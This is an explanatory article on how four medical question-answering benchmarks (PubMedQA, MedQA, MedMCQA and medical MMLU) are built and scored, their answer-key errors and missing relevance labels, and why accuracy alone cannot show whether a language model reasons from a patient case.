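# Why standard medical question-answering benchmarks reveal little about how models use clinical context

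## What do the four benchmarks ask, and how are they scored?

PubMedQA, MedQA, MedMCQA and the medical part of MMLU are benchmarks that researchers use to measure how well language models handle medicine. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, used to compare models. A language model ("model" for short) is an AI system, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that learns from very large amounts of text and answers questions in writing. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) names MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA as the three tests that have come to define medical question answering. MMLU is a general-knowledge benchmark with some medical subjects, and researchers often report its medical results alongside the other three.

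Many medical exam questions open with a patient case, or vignette, that gives the patient's age, complaint, history, examination findings and lab results. Clinical context is a broader term for everything a question supplies about the particular situation. In PubMedQA, it is the summary of a research study rather than a description of a single patient. The amount of clinical context varies widely between benchmarks. All of them score only whether the final choice is right, so a high score doesn't show that a model works from these details as a doctor would.

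### How a model gets its score

Each question has a short list of possible answers and an answer key, the option that the exam's writers or the benchmark's makers recorded as correct. The score is the accuracy:

accuracy = (answers that match the key) ÷ (questions asked)

Every question counts the same, and only the chosen letter is scored, not the reasoning behind it. MedQA's test set has 1,273 questions, so the best recent score of 94.7% means 1,205 correct answers and 68 wrong ones. Random guessing among four options gives about 25%.

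Scoring a response requires identifying which option the model chose. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), who introduced MMLU in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, ended each prompt with "Answer:" and counted as the model's answer whichever of the letters A to D it rated most likely to come next. Current models usually write out some reasoning first, so a program has to find the choice in their text. This goes wrong more often than one might expect. In early runs for *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) noticed that their grader marked correct choices wrong when they were badly formatted. They rewrote it to accept the letter, the exact text of the option, or both together.

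Published scores for the same model can differ greatly as a result. Nananukul and Kejriwal report 89.9% on MedQA for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, but the model scored 43.3% on the *MedQA* leaderboard that Vals AI, a model-testing company, ran until April 2026. Vals AI drew its own 2,000 questions from MedQA and added versions with racial stereotypes written into them, but that seems unlikely to account for 46 points. Differences in prompting or in how the answer was extracted seem more likely causes. For most models that appear in both places, the gap is a few points.

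### The four question sets

In *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020) built MedQA from real and mock medical licensing exam questions that were free to read online, from the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. Quoted MedQA scores are nearly always for the English part, which has 12,723 questions in the style of the US Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). To comply with copyright law, the team randomly deleted one wrong option from each US question, leaving four options.

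These questions are long, averaging 116.6 tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks) and running up to 530. The team read 100 random English questions and found that 98 described a patient, compared with 25 of 100 for mainland China and 31 of 100 for Taiwan. In one English question, a 27-year-old man has had pain on urinating for three days. He uses condoms with his girlfriend but had unprotected sex on a recent trip. His urine contains white blood cells, but a culture grows nothing. The question also includes his type 1 diabetes, insulin pump, temperature, blood pressure and pulse, and his mother's rheumatoid arthritis. The candidate must choose the most likely cause from *Chlamydia trachomatis*, lupus, tuberculosis and syphilis. The correct answer is chlamydia.

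Other MedQA questions need two steps. One describes a 57-year-old man with weakness on his right side, a wasted forearm and abnormal reflexes. The candidate has to recognise ALS, a motor neurone disease the question never names, and then pick the gene mutation associated with it.

*MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) is a very different test from MedQA, though the two look similar on a results table. It contains 193,155 questions from two Indian entrance exams for postgraduate medical training, AIIMS PG and NEET PG, and from mock tests for them. The questions span 21 subjects, from biochemistry to surgery, and each has four options. They average about 13 tokens, a ninth of the MedQA average. A made-up question of typical length would be "Which cranial nerve supplies the lateral rectus muscle of the eye?", followed by four nerves. Such a question describes no patient and needs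 no close reading, so it tests only whether the candidate knows the fact.

A few MedMCQA questions are longer, up to 220 tokens, but they have little effect on published scores. The test set answers are not public, so researchers usually report results on a separate validation set of 4,183 questions, or on a sample of it. The longest question in that set has 88 tokens, fewer than the average MedQA question.

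The text in PubMedQA is longer still, but it describes research. Jin, Dhingra and colleagues (2019) built *PubMedQA* from papers in the PubMed database of medical literature whose titles are questions and whose abstracts, or summaries, end by answering them. They removed the conclusion from each abstract and kept the rest as context. The task is to answer the title question with "yes", "no" or "maybe". One question is whether giving statins before coronary bypass surgery reduces atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, afterwards. Among the 221 surgical patients in the abstract, atrial fibrillation followed in 16% of those on statins and 33% of the others, and the labelled answer is "yes".

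Most PubMedQA scores use 500 of the 1,000 questions that the team labelled by hand. The context averages about 239 words and gives group sizes, percentages and significance tests. In a sample of 200 questions, 96.5% required reasoning about numbers. The questions are about study populations and never require a decision about an individual. Of the 1,000 answers, 55.2% are "yes", 33.8% "no" and 11.0% "maybe", so a program that always answered "yes" would get more than half right.

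MMLU has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, including law, history and physics. Medical evaluations usually use six of these subjects: anatomy, clinical knowledge, college biology, college medicine, medical genetics and professional medicine. These six have 1,089 test questions, of which only the 272 in professional medicine are built on patient cases. Hendrycks and colleagues took those 272 from practice material for the same US licensing exam that MedQA draws on. In the example printed in their paper, a surgeon removes a 33-year-old man's thyroid because of cancer and ties off several bleeding vessels on the left side of the neck. The man's blood calcium is low afterwards, and the model must identify which vessel the surgeon damaged. The answer is a branch of the thyrocervical trunk, the artery that feeds the glands controlling calcium. Most of the other 817 questions test facts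 of anatomy, biology or genetics.

| Benchmark | Source | Questions usually scored | Options | Clinical context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (English) | US licensing exam, real and mock | 1,273 | 4 | A patient case, in almost every question |
| MedMCQA | Indian postgraduate entrance exams | 4,183, or a sample of 1,000 | 4 | Usually none |
| PubMedQA | Abstracts of medical studies | 500 | yes / no / maybe | A study of a group of patients |
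| MMLU, medical subjects | Practice exams and course material | 1,089 | 4 | A patient case in about a quarter |

An average over the four, which some summaries use to present a model's medical ability, therefore mixes different skills. Only MedQA and the professional medicine part of MMLU could show how a model handles a patient's details, and even MedQA's standing is open to argument. Yang, Vrettos and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine*, sorted 86 medical tasks by the kind of ability each one requires. They put MedQA, MedMCQA and the MMLU set under medical knowledge, and PubMedQA under understanding a text. They put none of the four under clinical judgement, meaning decisions that integrate information about a patient, which included tasks such as emergency triage. Leaving MedQA out of that class seems harsh, since many of its questions describe a patient, but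 many of those questions require only recall once the candidate has recognised the disease.

### Scores in late 2026

In September 2026, Nananukul and Kejriwal tested fourteen models on the ordinary multiple-choice versions of MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA. The table lists their best results next to older ones.

| Benchmark | Best system when the benchmark appeared | GPT-4 (2023) | Best of 14 models (2026) | Human comparison |
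|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 36.7% (2020) | 86.1% | 94.7% | 87% |
| MedMCQA | 47% (2022) | 73.7% | 83.8% | 90% |
| PubMedQA | 68.1% (2019) | 81.2% | 81.6% | 78% |

The figures in the human column need careful reading because each comes from a different kind of person. The MedQA figure, 87%, is about what Hendrycks and colleagues report for real licensing candidates at the 95th percentile. The MedMCQA figure is the average for merit candidates, the high scorers in the Indian exams. The PubMedQA figure is the score of one annotator who, like the models, read the abstract without its conclusion.

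Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Plus had the top score on all three, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna tied with it on MedQA and MedMCQA. Scores have risen most strikingly on MedQA, where the best system in 2020 scored 36.7%, barely above the 36.1% from a keyword search of medical textbooks. Qwen 3.5 9B, a model small enough to run on a hospital's own hardware, now scores 91.9%.

MedQA now shows little difference between the best models. Thirteen models on Vals AI's MedQA leaderboard score between 95.2% and 96.5%, among them GPT 5.1 (96.4%), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (96.4%), GPT 5.4 (96.1%) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (95.4%). OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, ranks first, and the cheap GPT 5 Mini ranks above Claude Opus 4.6. Because the test has so little left to measure among top models, Vals AI has stopped adding new ones, and its list ends with the models of spring 2026. Warner and colleagues tested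 61 models of all sizes and found a mean score of 78.4% on MedQA and 65.6% on MedMCQA, so both tests still separate small models from large ones.

Accuracy figures for the medical part of MMLU are harder to find for the newest models. Yang and colleagues report 93% accuracy on the 1,089 English questions, and 54% on the same questions in Yoruba, for Clef-flash, a small open model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. Their main tables give 0.98 or 0.99 for all four models they tested, but these figures are AUROC rather than accuracy. AUROC measures how well a model's probabilities separate right options from wrong ones, and Clef-flash has an AUROC of 0.99 with the same 93% accuracy.

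PubMedQA scores have hardly changed since GPT-4, and they hardly differ between models. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, was the weakest of the fourteen models on MedQA at 67.5%, some 27 points behind GPT-5.6 Luna. On PubMedQA the two scored 77.8% and 78.0%, a difference of one question. Newer systems score about the same. *Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026) reports 78.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and 78.4% for Jev, a model that, like Clef-flash, only assigns probabilities to options.

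Part of the trouble is the third option, "maybe," which is the keyed answer to 55 of the 500 test questions. Jev chose it for only 15 of those, and GPT-6 Sol did about as badly. The 40 misses make up more than a third of Jev's 108 errors. Whether results support "yes" or only "maybe" is often a matter of judgment, and the key is based on the agreement of two medical students, one of whom had read the paper's own conclusion. Some of the missing 20 points may therefore be disagreement with the key that more careful reading would not remove.

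## What do the benchmarks record about each question, and what do they leave out?

Each of the four benchmarks has one record per question, containing the question, the possible answers and the answer key. This is enough to compute accuracy, but not to find out how a model used the clinical context. None of the benchmarks has relevance labels, which are experts' marks on individual sentences of the context showing whether the answer depends on them. PubMedQA and MedMCQA include something like a rationale, a written account of why the correct answer follows, but it never affects a score.

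### How PubMedQA got its answer key

PubMedQA has the fullest records. TensorFlow's *pubmed qa* lists fields for the subject headings that librarians gave the paper, a "long answer", a final decision of yes, no or maybe, and the separate answers of the two medical students who labelled the question. Another field, "labels", holds the headings of the abstract's sections, not relevance labels. In one record on GitHub, about cell death in the leaves of the lace plant, the labels are "BACKGROUND" and "RESULTS".

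The long answer is the abstract's conclusion, which Jin and colleagues removed from the text that models read. It averages 43 words. For the statin question, the conclusion is that statins before bypass surgery seem to reduce atrial fibrillation afterwards. This is a thin rationale because it omits the numbers behind the finding. In training, they used the conclusions by having their model also predict which words each one contained. This improved 28 of 40 results, most of them slightly. At test time, nobody compares a model's answer with the conclusion.

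The two students produced the key in four steps:

1. They drew a paper at random and dropped it if "yes", "no" or "maybe" could not answer its title. About half of the titles failed, 1,091 of 2,173.
2. One student read the question, the abstract and the conclusion, and answered.
3. The other student read the question and the abstract without the conclusion, and answered.
4. If they agreed, their answer became the key. If not, they discussed the question until they agreed, or dropped it.

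The student who saw the conclusion matched the final key on 90.4% of the 500 test questions, and the student who did not see it matched on 78.0%. Papers usually quote the lower figure as the "human" score, and Jin and colleagues call it a lower bound on what people can do.

Both figures measure agreement with a key that the same two students wrote, so any question they agreed on from the start counted as correct for both. The student with the conclusion missed 48 questions and the student without it missed 110. If the final answer was always one of their two answers, they must have first disagreed on 158 questions, nearly a third of the test. Jin and colleagues estimate that as few as 1% of the answers in the key are wrong, by multiplying the two error rates and halving the result (0.096 × 0.22 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.01). This estimate counts only the cases where both students made the same mistake. It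 assumes that they erred independently and that every discussion ended at the right answer, which seems optimistic given how often they first disagreed. The records include both students' answers, so anyone can score models separately on the disputed questions.

The official PubMedQA leaderboard lists an accuracy of 78.0% as "Human Performance" and ranks it below eleven models. Accuracy can hide weak performance on the less common answers, which macro-F1 weights equally. Macro-F1 scores each of the three answers separately, combining how often the answer is right when given with the share of questions keyed to that answer that are answered correctly. It then averages the three scores, so "maybe" counts as much as "yes". A GPT-3.5 system from Microsoft has a higher accuracy than the student behind the human score, 79.6% to 78.0%, but a lower macro-F1, 55.8% to 72.2%. The student was presumably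 much better at recognising a "maybe". The leaderboard gives macro-F1 for only two of its 24 models.

Under the students' labelling rules, the correct answer is also "yes" if the treated and untreated groups differ significantly, and "no" if they do not. "Maybe" is for results that hold only under some conditions, or for only some of the treatments in the question, not for weak evidence. A doctor who answered "maybe" because a small trial found no significant difference would be reading it sensibly, but would be marked wrong.

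### Errors in the other answer keys

The answer keys for the other three benchmarks come from exams, question banks and practice material, and some of those questions have no good answer. Warner and colleagues read samples from several medical benchmarks and found a MedQA question that depends on an ECG (a heart tracing) missing from the text. One MedMCQA question asks which blade angle is appropriate for a dental cleaning procedure, but its options are only "A", "B", "C" and "D". Another begins "Sho structured primi gravida", probably a garbled "short-statured primigravida", meaning a short woman in her first pregnancy. Pal and colleagues had tried to remove questions that relied on images from MedMCQA and had checked the text with the proofreading tool Grammarly, but some faults evidently remained.

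Missing images turn up elsewhere too. For *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (2025), medical students screened questions from several benchmarks and threw out faulty ones. One MedQA case they removed, about a 60-year-old man with a rare skin disease, lacks the figure needed for the diagnosis. A model can still choose the keyed option on such questions and be scored correct, even though it cannot have used the missing ECG or figure.

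Wrong answer keys are harder to identify because doctors disagree. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) used 319 MedQA questions chosen to be difficult for a 2024 version of GPT-4. The model answered only 20% of them correctly according to the key, but one group of clinicians agreed with the model on about 54%. Some of those keys may be wrong, though the clinicians may also have disagreed with the key because the questions are hard, because they found the model's answers persuasive, or because some of them had trained in the UK while the exam follows US practice.

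Google researchers separated these possibilities more carefully when they relabelled MedQA in *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024). To avoid bias, raters first judged, without seeing the answer key, whether a question lacked information. They then saw the key and could still reject it. The team counted a label error if a rater's final answer left out the keyed option, and an ambiguous question if it included more than one option. They recomputed the model's accuracy after removing the faulty questions, identified once by majority vote and once by unanimous vote.

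Nananukul and Kejriwal estimated how much wrong answer keys change a comparison between models. They had Claude Opus 5.5 audit 612 questions from MedBullets, an exam-preparation site that is also one of MedQA's three US sources. The model answered each question, then judged the key. A second reviewer, told to defend the key, re-examined all 136 objections and upheld 125. Removing those 125 questions raised all twelve models' scores by two to three points and left their order almost unchanged. The audit mostly covered questions that models had missed or disputed, so the share of wrong keys in the whole set is lower than 125 in 612. The auditor is also a language model and may share the others' mistakes. On 45 questions where no model's answer matched the key, the reviewer chose the same answer as at least eight models, which could mean that the key is wrong or that all of these systems have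 learned the same wrong idea.

*Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) estimates that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain errors, though the rate varies widely by subject. Medical MMLU usually consists of six subjects, none of which is among the seven with the most errors. Some researchers also include virology, which is among those seven. *Enhancing Retrieval Augmentation via Adversarial Collaboration* (2025), for example, adds virology, nutrition and high school biology, which raises the number of questions from 1,089 to 2,174. Two papers can therefore both report "medical MMLU" while using different questions with different numbers of errors.

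Errors of this kind matter more as scores rise. A model that scores 96% on MedQA misses about 50 of the 1,273 test questions, and a few dozen faulty questions could account for many of those misses. A difference of a few points between high-scoring models would then be weak evidence of which one reads cases better.

### Explanations, reasoning types and textbook evidence

MedMCQA includes explanations of its answers, although researchers often describe medical benchmarks as having no rationales. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for MedMCQA* lists a field called "exp", an expert's explanation of the answer, alongside the subject and topic. The explanations average 66 tokens, about five times the length of the questions, but only 38 in the validation set, which supplies most published scores. Hao, Alhamoud and colleagues (2025) write in *MedPAIR* that medical benchmarks typically include only the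 question and answer. That is true of MMLU, whose questions come with four options and a key, and nearly true of MedQA.

These explanations are useful for teaching but were not written to show how a case leads to its answer. The dataset card includes one complete record. In it, a 40-year-old man has had a cough and fever for five days, and doctors find the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* in a lung abscess. His white cell count is 50,000, with many immature cells. The question is which term describes the blood findings, and the answer is a leukemoid reaction, a rise in white cells so large that it resembles leukaemia.

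The explanation defines the term, describes how bone marrow releases the cells, and then covers viral infections, parasites and low white cell counts. It doesn't mention the man, his cough or his abscess. A reader can work out that the count and the immature cells matter, because the definition refers to both, but nothing links the explanation to particular sentences of the question. A scoring program doesn't use the explanation.

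Researchers have also sorted questions by the kind of reasoning they require, but only in samples. Pal and colleagues say they sorted a random 25% of MedMCQA by hand into types such as factual recall, diagnosis, treatment and comparison of options. Taken literally, that is about 48,000 questions. They published the proportions as a chart, but the released records have no field for reasoning type, so someone who downloads MedMCQA can compute a model's accuracy in surgery or psychiatry but not on questions that require several steps of reasoning.

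For PubMedQA, Jin and colleagues analysed 200 questions. In 57.5% of them, the reader has to compare two or more groups of patients. Most of the rest involve the statistics of one group or its subgroups. In 75.5% of the sample, the abstract also describes its numbers in words, for instance by calling one rate "significantly lower" than another, while in 21.0% the reader has only the numbers. A model can answer from a phrase like "significantly lower" and ignore the percentages, so these questions require less numerical reasoning than they seem to. The released records do not label which questions come with only numbers. With that label, those questions could be scored separately, which would be a better test of reading data.

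The MedQA files are simpler. According to the GitHub repository *Code and data for MedQA*, each line of a file is one question, and a separate folder holds medical phrases that a program called MetaMap extracted from the questions. Hao and colleagues note that MedQA has no rationales written by experts.

MetaMap recognises medical vocabulary, so its phrases don't show which details are relevant to the answer. It should pick out "rheumatoid arthritis" as readily as "leukocyte esterase", whichever of them the answer depends on. Jin and colleagues used it to remove ordinary words from long questions before searching textbooks.

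The MedQA team had doctors look for evidence in textbooks rather than in the patient cases. The team collected 18 English medical textbooks and asked two doctors whether the books contained enough to answer a sample of questions. For the US exam, they did for 88 of 100 questions. Two doctors also checked whether a search program had found that evidence. Among its top 25 paragraphs for each question, they found complete evidence for 24% of questions, partial evidence for 8% and none for 68%. These numbers show whether the books and search results contained the necessary medical knowledge, but not which details of a patient's case a reader needs to apply it.

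*MedPRMBench* (2026) adds step-by-step solutions to exam questions, including some from MedQA and MedMCQA, and physicians checked those solutions.

### One patient case, sentence by sentence

The MedQA paper opens with the case of a 27-year-old man with painful urination. The dataset stores the full text of this question as one block, along with the four options (*Chlamydia trachomatis*, lupus, tuberculosis and syphilis) and the correct answer, chlamydia. The text has fourteen sentences before the question itself, and the dataset has no labels that distinguish one from another.

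Hao and colleagues defined three labels for sentences in a patient case. High relevance means that a reader must consider the sentence to answer correctly. Low relevance means that the sentence gives context or helps rule out an alternative but isn't essential. Irrelevant sentences have no bearing on the answer. The table illustrates these labels on this case, though a doctor might reasonably label several sentences differently.

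| What the sentence reports | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A man of 27 has pain on urinating | High | This is the complaint to explain |
| The pain began three days ago | Low | Tuberculosis usually develops more slowly |
| He has never had it before | Low | Counts slightly against a long illness |
| No visible blood in the urine, no pelvic pain | Low | Makes some other causes less likely |
| He uses condoms with his girlfriend | Low | She is an unlikely source of infection |
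| He had unprotected sex on a recent trip | High | Exposure to a sexually transmitted infection |
| He has type 1 diabetes and an insulin pump | Irrelevant | Does not help choose between the options |
| His mother has rheumatoid arthritis | Irrelevant | Same |
| Temperature, blood pressure and pulse | Low | No sign of severe illness |
| No sores on the penis, no rash | Low | Counts against syphilis and lupus |
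| No tenderness over the kidneys | Low | Counts against a kidney infection, which is not an option |
| Urine test positive for leukocyte esterase; no blood, glucose, ketones or protein | High | The enzyme comes from white blood cells, a sign of inflammation |
| White cells in the urine, but no casts or crystals | High | Confirms the inflammation |
| The urine culture grows nothing | High | The usual bacteria would have grown; chlamydia does not grow in a routine culture |

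The two irrelevant sentences are probably meant to mislead. Type 1 diabetes and rheumatoid arthritis are autoimmune diseases, as is lupus, so a candidate who gives weight to family history might choose lupus. Relevance labels would let a researcher check whether a model's answer depended on the arthritis or on the culture, but without them the record shows only that the model chose chlamydia.

The high-relevance sentences also narrow the diagnosis together. White cells in the urine with a negative culture fit both chlamydia and tuberculosis, since neither grows in a routine culture. The unprotected sex on holiday and the sudden onset make chlamydia a much better answer. A model that used the urine results but overlooked the trip would have had two candidates left and might have guessed correctly.

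The MedQA paper has something close to relevance labels for this one case. Its opening table italicizes helpful key words in two example questions, and the text lists the key findings for this patient as no evident signs of urethritis (inflammation of the urethra), white cells in the urine and a positive leukocyte esterase test. The list omits both the trip and the negative culture. It also follows a textbook passage about men whose chlamydia causes no obvious signs or symptoms, although this man came in because urinating hurt. The team seems to have marked the words a search program needs to match the textbook, rather than the facts a doctor would use. A useful set of labels would need several medically trained people to read each case independently.

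Relevance labels also have to be specific to each question. Another case in the MedQA paper describes a 67-year-old man with a mild cough and a frequent need to urinate, who has smoked a pack a day since he was 20. The question is which test he needs now, and the options include a sputum culture, a bladder ultrasound and a prostate test. The answer is an abdominal ultrasound, which doctors offer to older men who have smoked, to look for a swelling of the main artery in the abdomen. His age and smoking decide the answer, and both symptoms are distractors. If the question had been what was causing his cough, the cough would have been highly relevant. A program that marked medical terms by their general importance would label this case incorrectly.

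Hao and colleagues collected sentence labels of this kind from medical trainees for 1,300 questions, 193 of them from the professional medicine part of MMLU. The benchmarks don't include such labels. A figure in the PubMedQA paper highlights the supporting fact for the statin question, but the other 999 hand-labelled questions have no such highlighting. As Jin and colleagues describe it, the official PubMedQA scoring script accepts only the paper's identification number and "yes", "no" or "maybe", so a model cannot submit its reasons.

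| | PubMedQA | MedQA (English) | MedMCQA | MMLU, medical subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | Yes, no or maybe, agreed by two medical students | One option, from question banks | One option, from exams and mock tests | One option, from practice and course material |
| Rationale | The abstract's conclusion, about 43 words | None | An expert's explanation, about 66 tokens | None |
| Relevance labels | None; one example in the paper | None; key words for two examples in the paper | None | None in the benchmark |
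| Reasoning type | 200 questions, in the paper only | 100 questions sorted into case or fact, in the paper only | A sample, in the paper only | None |
| What the score uses | Answer key only | Answer key only | Answer key only | Answer key only |

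## Why does a correct answer not show that the model used the case?

Several quite different processes can lead a model to the keyed option, and its accuracy gives no sign of which one did.

### Four ways to reach the same option

NBME, which develops questions for the US licensing exam, includes a typical patient case in its question-writing guide (2021). A 32-year-old man has had worsening weakness in his arms and legs for four days. He had a respiratory infection ten days ago. His breathing is fast and shallow, both sides of his face are weak, his sensation is normal and he has no tendon reflexes. The answer is Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves. The other options are acute disseminated encephalomyelitis (inflammation of the brain and spinal cord), myasthenia gravis, polio and polymyositis (inflammation of the muscles).

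A model could choose Guillain-Barré syndrome in at least four ways:

1. It could work from the findings. Missing reflexes suggest a problem in the nerves, since myasthenia and polymyositis usually spare the reflexes. Polio tends to weaken one side more than the other, and this man's weakness is symmetrical.
2. It could match one striking phrase. Textbooks often mention a recent infection followed by weakness when they describe Guillain-Barré syndrome.
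3. It could eliminate weak options. Polio is now very rare and polymyositis develops over weeks or months, which leaves three options to guess from.
4. It could remember the question. The guide is free online and has an asterisk beside the correct option, so a model may well have met this exact question in training.

A model that matched the phrase would give the same answer even if the man's reflexes were brisk, which should make a doctor doubt the diagnosis. A model that remembered the question might do the same. Experienced doctors often diagnose by recognising patterns too, but they use patterns of several findings and notice when one doesn't fit.

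### Two models with the same score

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, each with a patient case. Model A uses the case to answer every question, while Model B uses it on 400 and picks the familiar-looking option on the other 600.

| | Right when working from the case | Right when picking the familiar option | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 900 of 1,000 | – | 90% |
| Model B | 380 of 400 | 520 of 600 | 90% |

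The general formula has three unknowns. Let *s* be the share of questions on which a model works from the case, *a* its accuracy on those questions and *g* its accuracy on the rest:

accuracy = *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *g*

For Model A this is 1 × 0.90, and for Model B it is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.867. Both come to 0.90. A benchmark measures only the left side of the equation, which many combinations of values on the right can produce, including those of a model that never works from the case and picks the familiar option correctly 90% of the time. Increasing the number of questions from 1,000 to 100,000 would make the margin of error much smaller than its current two points or so either way, but the two models would still tie.

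The two models would score differently on patients whose details make the usual answer wrong. If the familiar option were right for only half of Model B's 600 questions, it would get 380 + 300 = 680 right, or 68%. Model A would stay near 90% if it handled the unusual patients as well as the typical ones.

Exam questions probably contain too few such patients to expose Model B. NBME advises question writers not to base cases too closely on real patients, who often have atypical features that could confuse candidates. It also tells them to focus on common or potentially catastrophic problems and to avoid "zebras", the medical nickname for rare diagnoses. This is sensible advice for testing students, but it means the familiar answer is often right.

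### Do the questions a model misses give it away?

Accuracy ignores which questions a model got right, and that information might help. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Competency, Not Performance*, used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how hard each question is along with how able each candidate is. In their version, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

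P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Here θ is the model's ability in a topic, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* (not the *a* above) is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. With *a* = 1, a model of ability 1 has an 88% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty −1, a 50% chance at difficulty 1 and a 12% chance at difficulty 3.

The team ran 71 models on 1,100 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and a harder set called MedXpertQA. They discarded questions whose results didn't fit with others on the same topic, leaving 645. The fitted equations correctly predicted 83.3% of the answers they had held back, so the estimates reflect stable properties of the models and questions.

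For most models, accuracy fell steadily as the questions got harder, though GPT-5, the top model, still got 65.8% of the hardest group right. But some models missed easy questions and got harder ones right. OpenAI's codex-mini, one of the fifteen strongest, answered 88.5% of the easiest questions correctly and 98.1% of the next group. This is odd for a model that answers from medical understanding, but it would make sense if the wording of some easy questions had misled codex-mini.

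Luo and colleagues caution that the pattern alone doesn't establish its cause. In some cases, the cause may be badly formatted replies, because their prompt required a single letter and their program counted any other reply as a failure. This seems likely for one small programming model with the same pattern, which scored 9.6% on easy questions, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

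Scoring each question separately would distinguish Model B from Model A only if Model B, by choosing familiar-looking options, failed questions that most models find easy. Model B would probably get those questions right, because a question is often easy precisely when the familiar option is correct. Both models would then do well on easy questions and worse on hard ones.

### What a second score adds

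A partial-input test is more direct. It hides part of each question and measures how much accuracy remains. Suppose a model gets 94 of 100 questions right with the patient case and 54 right when it sees only the final question and the options. The table shows the two extreme ways this could happen.

| | Fewest corrected by the case | Most corrected by the case |
|---|---|---|
| Right with and without the case | 54 | 48 |
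| Right only with the case | 40 | 46 |
| Right only without the case | 0 | 6 |
| Wrong both times | 6 | 0 |

In both columns, the model gets 94 answers right with the case and 54 without, so the case turned at least 40 wrong answers into right ones. The gap between the two scores is therefore a lower bound on the share of answers that the case changed. Accuracy alone cannot establish this, because a model that ignored every case could also score 94%.

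A model may use the case on more questions than the gap indicates. For example, one question in the MedQA paper describes a young man with painful urination. With the case hidden, a model might choose chlamydia over tuberculosis, lupus and syphilis simply because chlamydia is common. With the case visible, it might work out the same answer from the white cells, the negative culture and the unprotected sex. This question would add nothing to the gap, even though the model used the case. A model could work from all 100 cases and still produce a gap of 40. For the same reason, a small gap does not prove that a model ignored the cases.

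Lucky guesses can also make the model seem to use the case less than it does. Suppose that, without the case, it knows some answers and guesses evenly among four options on the rest. To score 54%, it would need to know about 39 of every 100 answers and guess about 15 more correctly. With the case, it may work out those 15 properly, but the gap between its scores with and without the case doesn't include them. On these assumptions, the case accounts for about 55 of the 94 correct answers instead of 40.

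A changed answer also doesn't show which part of the case mattered. If "respiratory infection 10 days ago" is enough to make a model choose Guillain-Barré syndrome, hiding the case will cause a large drop in its score, even though the model used only that sentence and ignored the reflexes. Detecting this requires changing individual details of the case.

### Human candidates are also judged by their answers

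Licensing boards see only the options that candidates choose, and few people think doctors' exam results are meaningless. It's fair to ask why a correct answer should be good enough evidence when a medical student gives it but not when a model does.

According to NBME, candidates who choose the keyed option earn credit "because they are demonstrating what the examination item is designed to measure". Many pages of its guide explain how to write questions that make this true. For example, under the "cover-the-options" rule, a candidate who knows the subject should usually be able to answer from the case and the question alone. Wrong options should also be plausible enough to attract candidates who don't know the answer.

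Writers also have to remove clues that help people who are merely good at tests. In one flawed question, a man speaks of the world as "unreal" and the answer is "derealization", the only option containing "real". Another asks in what form local anaesthetics work best:

- anionic, acting from inside the nerve membrane
- cationic, acting from inside
- cationic, acting from outside
- uncharged, acting from inside
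- uncharged, acting from outside

A candidate who knows no pharmacology can answer this question correctly by counting words in the options. "Inside" appears more often than "outside" and "anionic" appears only once, which leaves the cationic and uncharged forms acting from inside. Three of the five options involve a charge, so the candidate picks the cationic form. Counting works here because question writers tend to start from the right answer and make the wrong ones by varying it.

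Exam writers then check how candidates responded. If almost nobody chooses a particular wrong option, that option was probably implausible. If a question suddenly becomes much easier for later groups, they may have known the question beforehand.

*Verbosity, window dressing, and red herrings* (Case, Swanson and Becker, 1996) compared questions with no case, a short case and a long case. Questions became harder as candidates had to interpret more of the findings themselves, but the longer versions were not significantly better at separating strong candidates from weak ones. NBME prints one such set of questions about a kidney disorder in young children. The percentages are the shares of candidates in the top and bottom fifths of the exam who answered correctly.

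| Version | What the candidate reads | Top fifth | Bottom fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No case | The name of the syndrome | 99% | 90% |
| Short case | Swelling described in medical terms, with test results | 98% | 82% |
| Long case | Swollen eyes and ankles, a fluid-filled abdomen, test results | 98% | 66% |

About a quarter of the weaker candidates seem to have known the fact but could not find it from the long description. That supports the idea that a case requires more than recall. But this is only one question, and the top fifth scored almost the same on all three versions. For candidates this strong, the score cannot show whether the case added any work, and much the same is now true of most leading models on MedQA.

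The inference from a correct answer to the reasoning behind it is often untested for human candidates too. The 1999 edition of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the main US guidelines for test makers, calls for evidence whenever a score's meaning depends on an assumption about how candidates think. Test makers could get this evidence by interviewing candidates, tracking their eye movements or timing their answers, but *Validity evidence based on response processes* (Padilla and Benítez, 2014) reports that they rarely do. One review cited in the paper found such evidence in only 1.8% of papers on test validity, and Padilla and Benítez's own search of journals since 1999 found just 63 studies. In one exception, the makers of an adult education test in Massachusetts used response times to check whether people were guessing without reading the questions, and concluded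 that they were not.

Exam boards also assume, mostly without direct evidence, that candidates work from the case. Being wrong matters less for them, because the written exam is one of several requirements, and the others offer many chances to catch a candidate who has learned to match phrases to diseases. US doctors must finish medical school, including supervised work with patients, and then at least a year of hospital training. The last part of the licensing exam includes computer simulations in which candidates type orders for tests and treatments as the patient's condition changes, with no list of options. Until 2020, candidates also had to question and examine actors playing patients.

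### Which of these assumptions carry over to models?

The assumption that a correct answer requires medical knowledge applies best to models. A model cannot score 95% on MedQA by counting words in the options, and even choosing the familiar disease requires knowing which diseases go with which symptoms.
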